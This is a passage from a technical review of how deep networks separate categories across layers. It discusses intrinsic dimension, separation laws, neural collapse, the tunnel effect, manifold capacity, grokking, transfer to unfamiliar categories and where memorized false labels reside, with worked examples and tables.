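However, TwoNN might not detect this rise, because it uses only each point's two nearest neighbors. If the ten categories are compact and far apart, both neighbors belong to the same category as the point, and the estimate is 1 instead of 10. With thousands of categories and one sample of each, the neighbors come from other categories, and the estimate reflects how the categories differ. Valeriani and colleagues used 300 images per category, which is closer to the first case, while the random pieces of text that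 Cheng and colleagues used are closer to the second.

We can therefore infer little about category manifolds from a peak in intrinsic dimension without also measuring the manifolds separately. Cohen and colleagues measured them in AlexNet and found that their dimension also rose in the middle layers before it fell.

### Distances within and between categories

The generalized discrimination value (GDV) compares distances within categories to distances between them. Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2019), in *How deep is deep enough?*, first rescale every unit to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of ½, then calculate

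GDV = (average distance within categories − average distance between categories) / √N

where N is the number of units. The value is about 0 for random labels and −1 for two equally common categories that have each collapsed to a point.

In fully connected networks with 15 layers, the value went through up to three phases. It first stayed level or rose, then dropped quickly for five layers, and finally leveled off or fell more slowly. The first phase was absent for handwritten digits (MNIST), lasted two layers for pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and lasted five for CIFAR-10. Networks with 3, 7, 11 and 15 layers all followed the same curve on CIFAR-10, so a deeper network continued the process instead of spreading it over more layers.

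A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and tested on other photographs had no such rapid phase, and the value dropped sharply only in the second-to-last layer. This resembles the late rise in capacity, although the test categories also differed from the training categories.

The GDV can stay close to zero when categories are perfectly separable, because it gives every unit equal weight. Suppose one unit out of 100 is always high for dogs and low for cats, and the other 99 vary at random. A linear readout can use that one unit and make no errors. But the average distance between a dog and a cat is only about 1 percent larger than between two dogs, and the GDV is about −0.007. Categories can therefore become more linearly separable across layers while the GDV curve stays flat.

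### Equal progress in every layer

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, use a measure they call separation fuzziness:

D = Tr(S_w S_b⁺)

S_w describes the spread of points around their category's mean, and S_b the spread of the category means around the overall mean. Tr adds up the diagonal entries of the matrix, and ⁺ marks a kind of inverse that works even though the means vary in only a few directions. Lower values of D mean better separation. For two equally common categories along a line, D is the variance within the categories divided by the variance of their means. If the means are at −1 and 1 and each category has a standard deviation of ½, D is ¼.

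He and Su found that each layer multiplies the fuzziness by roughly the same factor ρ, so that after l layers

D_l ≈ ρ^l × D₀

In a 20-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST, ρ was 0.818, so the fuzziness halved about every three and a half layers and fell to about 2 percent of its input value by the last hidden layer. AlexNet and VGG-13 showed the same pattern when trained on Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10. Residual networks also showed it when each block was counted as one step, though it was less clear in ResNet-18. The pattern did not appear in BERT.

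The law describes training images and appears only late in training. In the 20-layer network, it emerged after about 100 of 600 passes through the data. It also requires batch normalization, which rescales a layer's activations across a group of examples. He and Su tried several learning rates and kept the network that fit the law best. Choosing the best fit is a reasonable way to show that the pattern can occur, but it makes the pattern look more common than it is.

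The law has mathematical support only for networks without nonlinear steps. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) proves a steady decline for such networks under certain conditions, and *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (2023) offers a related theory. But both papers measure separation differently from He and Su. The first divides the total variance within categories by the total variance between them, and a linear layer can lower this ratio by shrinking irrelevant directions. He and Su's measure hardly changes under linear transformations, so the proofs do not explain their result.

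### Collapse within categories

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after a network classifies every training example correctly. They found that, in the last layer, the points of each category gather so closely around their mean that the remaining variation is negligible. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) notes that this collapse is usually incomplete in practice.

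Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, looked for this collapse in the intermediate layers of three types of network. Almost all of the reduction in spread within categories came in the early layers, while the angles between category means kept growing through the full depth. The exception was CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 categories, where the spread within categories did not fall significantly during training.

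When all categories are the same size, the spread measure of Parker and colleagues equals He and Su's fuzziness divided by the number of categories, so the two studies' results for the same quantity seem to conflict. Part of the difference could come from the scale, because a decline by a constant proportion per layer is a straight line on a logarithmic scale but looks like an early drop followed by a plateau on a linear one. At ρ = 0.818, the first ten layers remove 87 percent of the fuzziness, so the remaining layers can remove at most 13 percent.

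### The tunnel effect

Linear probes suggest that some networks finish separating their categories well before their last layer. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained a probe on every layer and found the first layer where the probe's accuracy exceeded 95 or 98 percent of the network's final accuracy. They call the layers up to this point the extractor and the rest the tunnel.

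| Network | Images | Layers | Exceeds 95% at layer | Exceeds 98% at layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | CIFAR-10 | 13 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 19 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 19 | 8 | 8 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 34 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 34 | 29 | 30 |

Masarczyk and colleagues describe the representations at the start of the tunnel as linearly separable, but they show only that a probe is almost as accurate there as at the end. Where the tunnel starts can also depend heavily on the threshold used to define it. For ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, raising the threshold from 95 to 98 percent moves the start from layer 20 to layer 29.

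The tunnel still changes the representations. In VGG-19, the points of each category moved closer to their center, and the centers moved apart. The number of directions with substantial variance fell to about ten, matching the number of categories. The tunnel's weights matter too, since resetting them to their initial values made the network much less accurate.

The compression hurts performance on other tasks. When Masarczyk and colleagues trained probes on categories the network had never learned, the last layer before the tunnel usually worked best. The compression reduces variation that is irrelevant to the original categories but can distinguish the new ones.

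### One network, three profiles

The three accounts of depth could all hold in a single network. Manifold capacity rises mostly in the last layers, fuzziness falls by the same proportion from each layer to the next, and probe accuracy levels off early.

Suppose every layer has 1,000 units, and the centers of two equally common categories lie on opposite sides of the origin, each at a distance of 1. The points of each category follow a bell curve around its center, with the same spread in every direction. The fuzziness is the variance in any one direction. The network has five blocks of layers, and each block divides the fuzziness by four.

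Measuring capacity exactly would require a finite set of samples. A simple substitute is 2 divided by the smallest number of random directions with which a linear readout still gets 97.7 percent of the points right. Projecting the points onto n random directions multiplies the squared distance between the centers by about n/1,000 but leaves the scatter in each direction unchanged, so the required number of directions is 4,000 times the fuzziness.

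| After block | Fuzziness | Best linear accuracy | Random directions needed | Substitute for capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 4 | 69% | more than 1,000 | below 0.002 |
| 1 | 1 | 84% | more than 1,000 | below 0.002 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 97.7% | 1,000 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 1/16 | over 99.9% | 250 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 1/64 | over 99.9% | 63 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 1/256 | over 99.9% | 16 | 0.13 |

Judged by probe accuracy, the categories are almost separable after block 2, and the rest of the network is a tunnel. On a logarithmic plot of fuzziness, every block contributes equally. On an ordinary plot of capacity, three-quarters of the final value comes from block 5. All three descriptions are correct, because accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, while fuzziness can keep falling and capacity can keep rising.

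The same reasoning applies to AlexNet's tenfold rise in capacity. If each of the seven layers before the final classifier raised capacity by the same proportion, the last two would account for 54 percent of the increase. AlexNet's late rise is therefore compatible with each layer raising capacity by roughly the same proportion.

This example shows only that the findings can be compatible, because the capacity, fuzziness and tunnel studies did not apply all three measures to the same trained network.

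### Differences that remain

Some disagreements remain whatever scale is used. In very deep networks trained on ImageNet, the late gain also appears in other measures, such as the accuracy of linear probes on ResNet-152. Valeriani and colleagues cite earlier work on deep convolutional networks in which the nearest neighbors of each image changed substantially only in the last layers. The change would not be so sudden if dozens of layers contributed equally.

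The difficulty of the task probably explains part of the difference. When Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on more categories, the tunnel started at a later layer. ResNet-34 reached 95 percent of its final accuracy at layer 20 on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and at layer 29 on CIFAR-100, which has 100. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so networks trained on it may have few layers left for a tunnel.

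The studies also disagree about what happens when a network gets deeper. Schilling and colleagues found the same curve whatever the total depth, and Masarczyk and colleagues found that extra layers in fully connected networks only lengthened the tunnel. In He and Su's networks, progress was instead spread across the extra layers. Their 8-layer networks ended with lower fuzziness than their 20-layer ones, so they must have made much more progress per layer.

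Training conditions could account for this conflict. Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024), in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, trained the same seven-hidden-layer network on MNIST with three different settings. Separation occurred mostly in the early layers with one setting, evenly across the layers with another, and mostly in the later layers with the third. More strongly nonlinear units shifted separation toward the later layers. More randomness in training, such as a higher learning rate or smaller batches of examples, shifted it toward the earlier ones. They report that as many networks break He and Su's law as follow it.

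Shi and colleagues explain the pattern by analogy with a chain of blocks connected by springs. Each spring stands for a layer, and its stretch stands for the separation that layer adds. Training pulls on the output end. Friction, which stands for nonlinearity, absorbs part of the pull at each block, so the springs near the input stretch less. Shaking the chain, which stands for randomness, reduces the effect of friction and evens out the stretch. With enough shaking, the springs near the input can stretch more than the others. The analogy reproduces the measured curves well, but it does not show how gradients and weights produce them.

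The even progress that He and Su found is therefore one possible outcome of training, and their choice of learning rate favored it. For the same reason, other image classifiers with the same design as the networks Cohen and colleagues measured may not show the same late rise.

### Progress toward the next token

He and Su (2024), in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, report a similar law for generative language models, including versions of GPT, Llama and Mistral. They fitted a linear formula to predict the next token from a layer's representation, then measured the share of variance it left unexplained. Each layer reduced this share by about the same proportion. In GPT-1, each layer multiplied it by 0.993, so the total reduction over the 12 layers was only about 7 percent.

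This is weak evidence about separability because the formula predicts the next token's number in the vocabulary list. If "milk" is token 4,000, a prediction of 4,001 counts as nearly right, even if token 4,001 is "treaty". Renumbering the vocabulary would change the results without changing the model. Common tokens often have low numbers, so the measure may partly track how common the next token is.

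He and Su's comparison between tokens is more informative because it uses the same numbering for all of them. In deeper layers, the current and previous tokens were harder to predict from a representation, while the next token was easier to predict. This matches the findings for text transformers, in which a visible word's identity becomes harder to recover as the network forms its prediction.

*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how often a linear map fitted to each layer ranks the model's eventual output token first. In two 32-billion-parameter models with vocabularies of about 100,000 tokens, the map did so about 20 percent of the time from the first layer onward. Each model's own output layer, applied directly to the same early representations, identified almost none of the output tokens. The early layers therefore contain some linearly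 readable information about the output token, but in directions that the output layer does not use.

The study also tracked how the directions that contain this information change with depth. Their similarity across layers rose, stayed level and then fell, which suggests three distinct phases rather than equal steps. As with image networks, the accuracy of a readout can improve steadily even while the directions it depends on change abruptly.

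## How does separability form in training, and does it predict generalization?

A network can separate all its training examples and still fail on new ones. With enough units, a linear readout can fit even random labels, but it then predicts the labels of new points no better than chance. Accuracy on held-out examples reveals this failure, but it covers only the categories the network was trained on and hardly differs between networks that have all learned their task well. Researchers have therefore tested whether the geometry of category manifolds predicts aspects of generalization that held-out accuracy doesn't measure.

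Manifold capacity does not test a boundary on new examples, so Li and colleagues propose the margin as a proxy for test accuracy. If a layer holds α manifolds per dimension, with radius R and dimension D, the widest possible margin is about

κ = √((1 + R²)/α) − R√D

With R = 1, D = 40 and α = 0.05, the layer is exactly at capacity and the margin is zero. Halving D to 20 raises the margin to 1.9, so a new point can move further before it crosses the boundary. In trained ResNets, the margin grew about sevenfold from the pixels to the last layer.

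### Fixed and learned features

Training can improve a network's answers in two ways. In "lazy" training, the hidden layers' features barely change, and most of the improvement comes from changes to the readout. In "rich" training, the features adapt to the task. Test accuracy rises in both cases, so we can't use it to distinguish them.

In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues trained VGG-11 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and varied how fast the hidden layers learned relative to the readout. Capacity, measured on test images at the last layer, increased as training became richer. In two-layer networks trained on random clouds of points, capacity distinguished levels of richness better than accuracy or the size of the weight changes did.

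They also proved a link between capacity and accuracy in a simple case, a large two-layer network with a fixed random readout after one step of training. A larger step gives higher capacity, and accuracy on new inputs rises with capacity. The proof does not cover later steps, and it assumes that the labels depend on a single direction in the input. A network in this setting has no misleading features to learn, so it is unsurprising that capacity and accuracy rise together.

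Networks can reach the same capacity with different geometry. As training went from lazy to rich, the manifolds in the two-layer networks ended with a smaller radius and dimension. With still richer training, the dimension fell further but the radius grew again. Chou, Le and colleagues also trained recurrent networks on decision tasks from neuroscience, starting from weight matrices of different rank (the number of independent directions in the matrix). All the networks ended with about the same capacity. The low-rank networks gained more because they started with less capacity, and their manifolds ended with a larger radius and a smaller dimension than those in the other networks.

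The geometry of VGG-11 kept changing after its accuracy on CIFAR-10 had leveled off. Chou, Le and colleagues distinguish four stages: the manifolds shrink, become more aligned with each other, become less aligned as they move apart, and finally settle while their centers lose a little more alignment. These stages are less certain than the effect of rich training because they come from one training setup and each curve was rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which makes small changes look as large as big ones.

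### Sudden accuracy from gradual learning

In grokking, a network fits its training data quickly but performs near chance on test data until much later, when its test accuracy rises abruptly. *Two Speeds of Learning* examined this in networks trained to add numbers modulo 113, combine permutations of five items, or compute the parity of three unknown positions in a string of 40 bits. It tracked the final linear readout separately from the representation the readout receives.

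Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023 that grokking marks a switch from lazy to rich training. Read strictly, their explanation implies that the representation should hardly improve until test accuracy begins to rise. *Two Speeds of Learning* measured the critical dimension, the number of dimensions needed to keep the categories separable, and found that it fell throughout training. Roughly 20 to 80 percent of the drop for training inputs, and 5 to 50 percent for test inputs, came before test accuracy began to rise. The low end of the test range is close to what the earlier explanation predicts, so the evidence for gradual learning is stronger in some tasks than in others.

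The study attributes the delay to the readout, which fits the training examples before the representation is good enough to generalize. Its evidence is that similarities between representations matched similarities between labels much better for training inputs than for test inputs. This gap peaked around the time training accuracy reached 100 percent, then closed as test accuracy caught up. It was much smaller in control runs without grokking. However, for a linear readout this measure depends only on the representations, so the gap could instead mean that the earlier layers organize training inputs better than test inputs.

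Comparing the network's own readout with a linear probe is a cleaner test, and it showed that a case of grokking on handwritten digits was misleading. Earlier researchers had produced the delay in test accuracy by multiplying the initial weights by more than four and training on only 1,000 of 60,000 images. Before test accuracy rose, the probe's accuracy fell and the critical dimension grew, so the representation was getting worse. The network's readout also overfitted far more than the probe. Under standard training conditions, both problems disappeared along with the delay. The study reports a similar deterioration when some training labels are wrong.

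### Predicting performance on unfamiliar categories

A harder test of generalization is whether a network's representations can separate categories it never learned. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues looked for ways to predict this from measurements on familiar images. They trained several kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with two optimizers, 16 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and three random seeds. All the networks correctly classified more than 99 percent of the training images and 88 to 95 percent of the test images. The researchers then froze the networks and trained linear probes on their last representations to recognize the categories of CIFAR-100 or ImageNet.

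Networks with nearly the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 could differ greatly in how well they handled new categories. The best predictors of performance on new categories were the effective dimension, effective utility and participation ratio of the CIFAR-10 manifolds, with higher values predicting better performance. CIFAR-10 accuracy was a weak and inconsistent predictor, as were simple statistics such as the share of active units. The pattern applies only to networks that have learned their original task about equally well, since untrained networks have a very high manifold dimension but generalize poorly.

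Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues then applied the markers to 20 ImageNet architectures, each with an older and a newer set of weights. They predicted that the set with both the higher effective dimension and the higher utility would do better on nine other datasets, and made no prediction if the differences were too small or conflicting. Three of the pairs show how varied the results were:

| Network | Weights | Effective dimension | ImageNet accuracy | Cars | Aircraft | Places |
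|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet_Y (1.6GF) | older | 11.1 | 78.0% | 53.9% | 42.8% | 44.7% |
| | newer | 8.6 | 80.9% | 40.6% | 25.9% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-50 | older | 9.2 | 78.5% | 42.3% | 27.6% | 43.3% |
| | newer | 10.6 | 81.6% | 47.5% | 28.0% | 46.6% |
| ViT-L | older | 9.6 | 85.2% | 84.2% | 45.5% | 51.4% |
| | newer | 6.5 | 88.1% | 87.2% | 55.8% | 52.0% |

The predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73 percent. Picking the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37 percent of the time, a figure that appears to cover all 20 architectures.

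This contrast makes the markers look more informative than they are. The newer weights are always more accurate on ImageNet, so the baseline always selects them. The markers pointed to the older weights for 13 of the 14 architectures in the published table. Always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons, or 67 percent. The markers did better than that only because they correctly pointed to the newer weights for WideResNet-50.

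The markers also made correct predictions more often for convolutional networks (80 of 99) than for vision transformers (12 of 27). Other geometric markers, including a measure of neural collapse, scored between 62 and 76 percent, so effective dimension and utility are not the only useful ones. When the unfamiliar images were noisy, foggy or otherwise corrupted versions of familiar categories, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor.

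### The dimension of the whole cloud

*On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) compared 52 ImageNet networks from 13 families. Yadav measured dimension as the participation ratio of all images together, without labels. Networks with a higher dimension at the last layer were more accurate. After controlling for the number of parameters, the correlation was 0.67 when dimension was measured on ImageNet images and 0.75 when it was measured on CIFAR-10 images.

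In 13 of the 14 ImageNet pairs that Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues list, the more accurate weights gave single categories a lower effective dimension, whereas Yadav's more accurate networks gave the whole cloud a higher one. These results need not conflict, because the two dimensions can change in opposite directions.

Yadav also found higher accuracy in networks where the dimension fell more from the first measured layer to the last, with a correlation of −0.71 on ImageNet after the same control. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, by contrast, treat strong compression as a warning sign. But the quantities again differ, since Yadav's ratio depends on the first layer as much as the last and predicts accuracy on familiar categories rather than unfamiliar ones.

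The direction of the relationship also changes between kinds of network. In eight BERT-style models fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, a lower dimension at the last layer went with higher accuracy (a correlation of −0.96). For 15 generative language models, Yadav reports a correlation of 0.69 between the last layer's dimension and the change in dimension across the network. That change is calculated partly from the last layer's dimension, so the result does not show that either predicts accuracy.

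Yadav's experiments do not establish that dimension affects accuracy. Adding noise to the last representation raised its dimension and lowered accuracy, but noise can cause errors regardless of dimension. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, noise raised the dimension from 10 to 229 but lowered accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. Removing directions was more informative. The network kept nearly all its accuracy with nine directions, the most in which the centers of ten categories can differ, and lost about 3 points with eight.

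### Learning a category from a few examples

The best geometry depends on the number of labeled examples. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, tested a ResNet-50 on pairs drawn from 1,000 categories it had never learned, such as coatis and numbats. They averaged the representations of a few examples of each category into a prototype and assigned each new image to the nearer prototype. Accuracy was 92.0 percent with one example per category and 98.6 percent with five. It was about 50 to 65 percent when they used pixels or an untrained network.

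Their theory predicts the error for category a, when the alternative is category b, from a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ½ × [S + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m] / √[1/(D_a m) + O_b/m + O_a]

- S, the signal, is the squared distance between the two manifolds' centers, divided by R_a².
- R_a and R_b are the manifolds' radii, here the typical distance of all points from their center rather than of anchor points alone.
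- m is the number of examples per category.
- D_a is the participation ratio of manifold a.
- O_a and O_b are the overlaps, which measure how much each manifold varies along the line between the centers.

The error is the probability that a number drawn from the standard bell curve exceeds this ratio. It is 16 percent at a ratio of 1 and 2.3 percent at a ratio of 2.

A higher dimension reduces the error, although it lowers capacity. Suppose the only example of a numbat is unusually dark. If animals vary mainly in darkness, many dark coatis will look closer to that numbat than to the example coati. If they vary in dozens of unrelated ways, darkness contributes little to the total distance, and the accidents of one example matter less. With equal radii, no overlap and S = 0.5, the formula gives these errors:

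| Manifold dimension | 1 example | 4 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 23% | 6.7% |
| 36 | 6.7% | 0.1% |

Quadrupling the dimension helps as much as quadrupling the number of examples. A higher dimension helps less as examples accumulate, because their average is already close to the true center. Capacity, by contrast, requires every point to be on the right side of the boundary, and each additional direction of variation makes that harder.

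A smaller radius helps in both settings. Halving both radii quadruples S, enough in this simple case to offset a 16-fold drop in dimension. Compression therefore does not have to harm few-shot learning if the manifolds shrink enough relative to the distance between their centers.

This trade-off between signal and dimension appears across the layers of trained networks. Sorscher and colleagues attributed the improvement in few-shot learning in the early layers to rising dimension and falling overlap. In the last layers, they attributed it to a sharp rise in signal, which came even as dimension shrank and overlap increased slightly. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2025) reports a strong negative correlation between signal and dimension, both across network layers and across areas of the human brain. A network may therefore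 be unable to raise one without lowering the other.

The theory also explains why errors can be lopsided. When distinguishing between two flowers, the classifier correctly identified 87 percent of prairie gentians but only 44 percent of plumbagos. When one manifold is larger than the other, its points lie farther from their own prototype, so the classifier mislabels them more often. *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) later used the same theory to predict how well networks generalize to new abstract rules in visual puzzles.

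### When compression harms transfer

The tunnel effect was an early sign that compressing familiar categories can make unfamiliar ones harder to separate. Chou, Le and colleagues found the same problem when they trained networks on CIFAR-10 and varied how rich the learned features were. As the features became richer, the accuracy of linear probes for CIFAR-100 first rose, then fell drastically at the richest settings. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not fall this way, even on corrupted images, so tests on familiar categories would not have revealed the damage.

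The manifolds of the unfamiliar categories grew in these networks rather than becoming too compact. They grew mainly in radius in VGG-11 and in dimension in ResNet-18, and their capacity fell. As in the tunnel, training probably removed variation that the new task needs. A network that learns to treat all sports cars alike may lose the details that distinguish one car model from another.

The ImageNet comparisons fit this explanation. In the ten convolutional networks where the markers favored the older weights, those weights were better for cars, aircraft and flowers in all ten, but for pets in only two. ImageNet contains many breeds of dog, so training on it rewards a network for keeping the details that distinguish them.

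The few-shot theory is a less likely explanation for these losses. In that theory, a high dimension helps less when there are many examples, and the probes were trained on the full training sets of the new tasks.

Other evidence suggests that this drawback depends on the original training. Sorscher and colleagues found that networks learned new categories better when they had been trained on more categories. Across architectures, higher ImageNet accuracy also correlated with better few-shot learning (0.92). These results are compatible with the comparisons between older and newer weights, because large differences in accuracy, such as that between AlexNet and a modern network, can reflect generally better features, while a gain of 3 points from a new training recipe may come from specializing in ImageNet.

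None of these experiments varied compression alone. The older and newer ImageNet weights also differ in regularization and in how the training images were altered, and either could affect transfer directly. The difference in transfer also shrank when Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on flowers and cars. The older versions sometimes learned faster at first, but both versions ended at similar accuracy.

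## Which layers learn and hold category information?

When capacity rises in a late layer, the separation may depend on features that earlier layers learned, so the rise alone doesn't show that the late layer learned the category. To find where learning happens, researchers have trained networks on false labels, returned single layers to an earlier state, and edited single facts in language models. In image networks, the early layers keep grouping images by their true category even after the network has memorized false labels for them. Researchers disagree about whether the last layers are responsible for the memorization.

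### Three meanings of "stored"

People who say a layer "stores" a category may mean that training has built an association into the layer's weights, which stay the same for every input. *LECAT* (2026) measures such associations in language models, for example by how strongly a model favors "fast" as the next word after "Airplanes are". It uses only the model's output, so it does not show which layers' weights hold them.

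A layer's activations can also hold information about the current input's category, meaning that some readout, however complicated, could recover the category from them. Holding this information requires no learning, because an image's pixels already contain it.

In a narrower sense, a layer stores a category only if a linear readout can recover it. Manifold capacity measures only this. It does not show what the layer's weights have learned, although researchers sometimes describe it as the number of categories a layer can store. If one layer separates dogs from cats and the next only copies the first layer's output, both have the same capacity. The distinction between retained and ready information in reasoning models also concerns activations, not weights.

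### Images with false labels

Mislabeled training images are useful here because their true category differs from the label the network learns. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, and ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They gave random labels to some of the training images, usually half. An image contains no information about its random label, so the network has to memorize it. They trained each network until it fitted more than 99 percent of the labels or had completed 1,000 epochs. On Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 memorized only some of the random labels.

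Stephenson and colleagues then measured the manifolds of four groups of examples at every layer:

| Group | Images | Label in training | Label that defines the manifolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpermuted | correctly labeled training images | true | true |
| Permuted | randomly labeled training images | random | random |
| Restored | the same images as in "permuted" | random | true |
| Test | new images | none | true |

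A cat photograph labelled "dog" during training belongs to the "dog" manifold in the permuted group and to the "cat" manifold in the restored group. Each measurement used 100 categories with 50 images each, so structureless data would have a capacity of 0.04.

At the epoch with the best test accuracy, the networks had not yet memorized the random labels. In VGG-16, the capacity of the permuted manifolds stayed near 0.04 in every layer. The capacity of the other three groups rose with depth, and restored images were as separable as test images. The network assigned many of the mislabeled images to their true category, although training penalized that answer.

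By the end of training, VGG-16 had memorized the random labels, but its early layers had hardly changed and still grouped the mislabeled images by their true category. From the second-to-last convolutional layer onward, the permuted manifolds, which group these images by random label, became much more separable as their radius and dimension shrank. In the same layers, the restored manifolds, which group the images by true category, became less separable than they had been at the best epoch.

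The change occurred in the last two layers of ResNet-18 and, more weakly, in the last three of AlexNet. It began earlier in a fully connected network with five hidden layers, which Stephenson and colleagues trained on artificial clusters. In that network, the capacity for random labels started to rise after the second layer, so memorization is not always confined to the very end of a network.

A probe can recover true categories from a network that has memorized false labels. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) described each category by the main directions of a layer's activations for its training images, and assigned each new image to the category whose directions were closest to its activations. They fitted this probe with the same corrupted labels used to train the network. When they randomized 80 percent of the labels of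 handwritten digits, a fully connected network classified 34 percent of test images correctly, while the probe on its later layers classified more than 80 percent correctly. For pictures of clothing, a convolutional network got about 25 percent right and the probe about 75 percent.

Part of this advantage probably comes from the probe, which summarizes each category with a few directions and cannot memorize individual images, so random labels partly cancel out. But the probe often did better on the network's layers than on the raw input, so training on mostly false labels still made the true categories easier for the probe to identify.

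### Rewinding a single layer

Capacity describes activations, so Stephenson and colleagues needed another experiment to test the weights. They took the fully trained VGG-16 and rewound one layer's weights to their values at an earlier epoch, leaving all other weights unchanged. Memorization had lowered test accuracy, but rewinding only the last convolutional layer restored it to more than 90 percent of its value at the best epoch, even though the three linear layers that follow kept their final weights. Rewinding an early layer did not help, and accuracy was lower the further back they went.

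In AlexNet, rewinding the last layer recovered a large part of the lost accuracy. In ResNet-18, the last two layers had this effect, and the final one worked best when rewound to epoch 0, before any training. The recovery therefore doesn't require the rewound layer to have learned anything useful. Removing the weights that regroup the mislabeled images may be enough, since a skip connection can carry the earlier layers' features past that layer.

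In the same experiment, the geometry of the early layers' representations settled early in training, but their weights kept changing for longer than those of the late layers, in ways that affected accuracy. A layer can therefore keep learning after its representation has stabilized.

### Why networks learn correct labels first

Training changes the weights according to the gradient, which gives the direction of change that reduces the error fastest. One might suspect that the early layers ignore false labels because their gradients are too small, but Stephenson and colleagues found that the gradients there did not vanish. They explain the delay by splitting the gradient into a part that depends on the labels and a part that does not. For the weight from unit j to the output for category c, the label-dependent part is

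−⟨P(c|x) × (φⱼ(x) − φ̄ⱼ)⟩

P(c|x) is 1 if image x has label c and 0 otherwise. φⱼ(x) is the unit's activation, φ̄ⱼ is its average over all images, and ⟨ ⟩ is the average over the training set. The part that does not depend on labels is close to zero at first, because an untrained network gives every category about the same probability.

Suppose that 250 photographs of dogs and 250 randomly chosen photographs are all labeled "dog". A unit's activation has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over all images, but its average for dogs is 0.5. The correctly labeled photographs then contribute 250 × 0.5 = 125 to the sum. The random photographs' contributions mostly cancel, leaving about √250, or 16, which may be positive or negative. With four times as many images, the two numbers would be 500 and 32. Early in training, learning therefore follows the features that images of a category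 share, and the measured gradients confirmed this.

The argument applies to every layer, so it explains why memorization comes late in training better than it explains why memorization appears in late layers. Stephenson and colleagues list the abrupt change with depth as an open question. In the last two layers of AlexNet, mislabeled images did contribute substantially to the gradient early in training, which is one clue.

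Stephenson and colleagues also used label noise to study double descent, in which the test error falls, rises and falls again as networks get larger. They trained ResNet-18 at different widths on CIFAR-100 with 10 percent random labels. At the end of training, the dimension of the test manifolds fell, rose and fell again with width, while their radius and center correlation changed in only one direction. The higher dimension could account for the lower accuracy at intermediate widths. They suggest, but did not test, that extra units let manifolds spread in more directions but also leave more room between them.

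### Resetting layers

The rewinding experiment built on *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, in which Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) reset one layer of a trained network to its initial random weights and measured accuracy without retraining. They called a layer critical if accuracy collapsed and ambient if accuracy hardly changed.

In a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, only the first layer was critical. In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, only the lower layers were critical. ResNets had critical blocks at several depths, but most of their blocks mattered little individually. Excluding the first block of each stage, resetting one block of a ResNet-152 raised its error on CIFAR-10 from 8.5 to 8.7 percent on average. More layers became critical when the network was narrower or the task harder.

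These results seem to conflict with the late rise in capacity, since the upper layers of a VGG network apparently don't need their training. But networks still depend on their ambient layers. When Zhang and colleagues gave a layer of the fully connected network new random weights instead of its own initial weights, accuracy fell to chance, because the rest of the network had adapted to those initial weights. Resetting all the ambient layers of a ResNet-152 together also worked badly, although the network tolerated a reset of about half its layers if they were well chosen. Masarczyk and colleagues similarly found that resetting a whole tunnel made a network much less accurate. The network may therefore need some of these layers to be trained, even if it can tolerate resetting any one of them.

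### Retraining layers on correct labels only

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) used resetting to study memorized labels, and they dispute that memorization happens in the last layers. They trained ResNet-9, ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, handwritten digits and photographed house numbers, with 10 percent of the images mislabeled.

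The rewinding experiment measured whether the network still gave the mislabeled training images their false labels. Before epoch 30, the network had learned fewer than 20 percent of these labels. Yet rewinding the finished network's final layers to their state before epoch 30 hardly reduced the number of false labels it reproduced. The layers that mattered most differed between the three architectures, and they were mostly the same layers that mattered for correctly labeled images.

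Rewinding can make a layer seem critical only because it was slow to learn. Maini and colleagues therefore reset one layer at a time, froze all the others, and retrained the reset layer using only correctly labeled images. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabeled images their false labels, even though the retraining had excluded those images. The other layers must have contained enough information to produce the false labels.

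Maini and colleagues point out that the result is inconclusive if the false labels don't return. The layer may have held them, or retraining may have found a different solution that fits the correct labels equally well. During retraining of one layer in the network for handwritten digits, accuracy on the false labels rose above 70 percent but ended below 10 percent.

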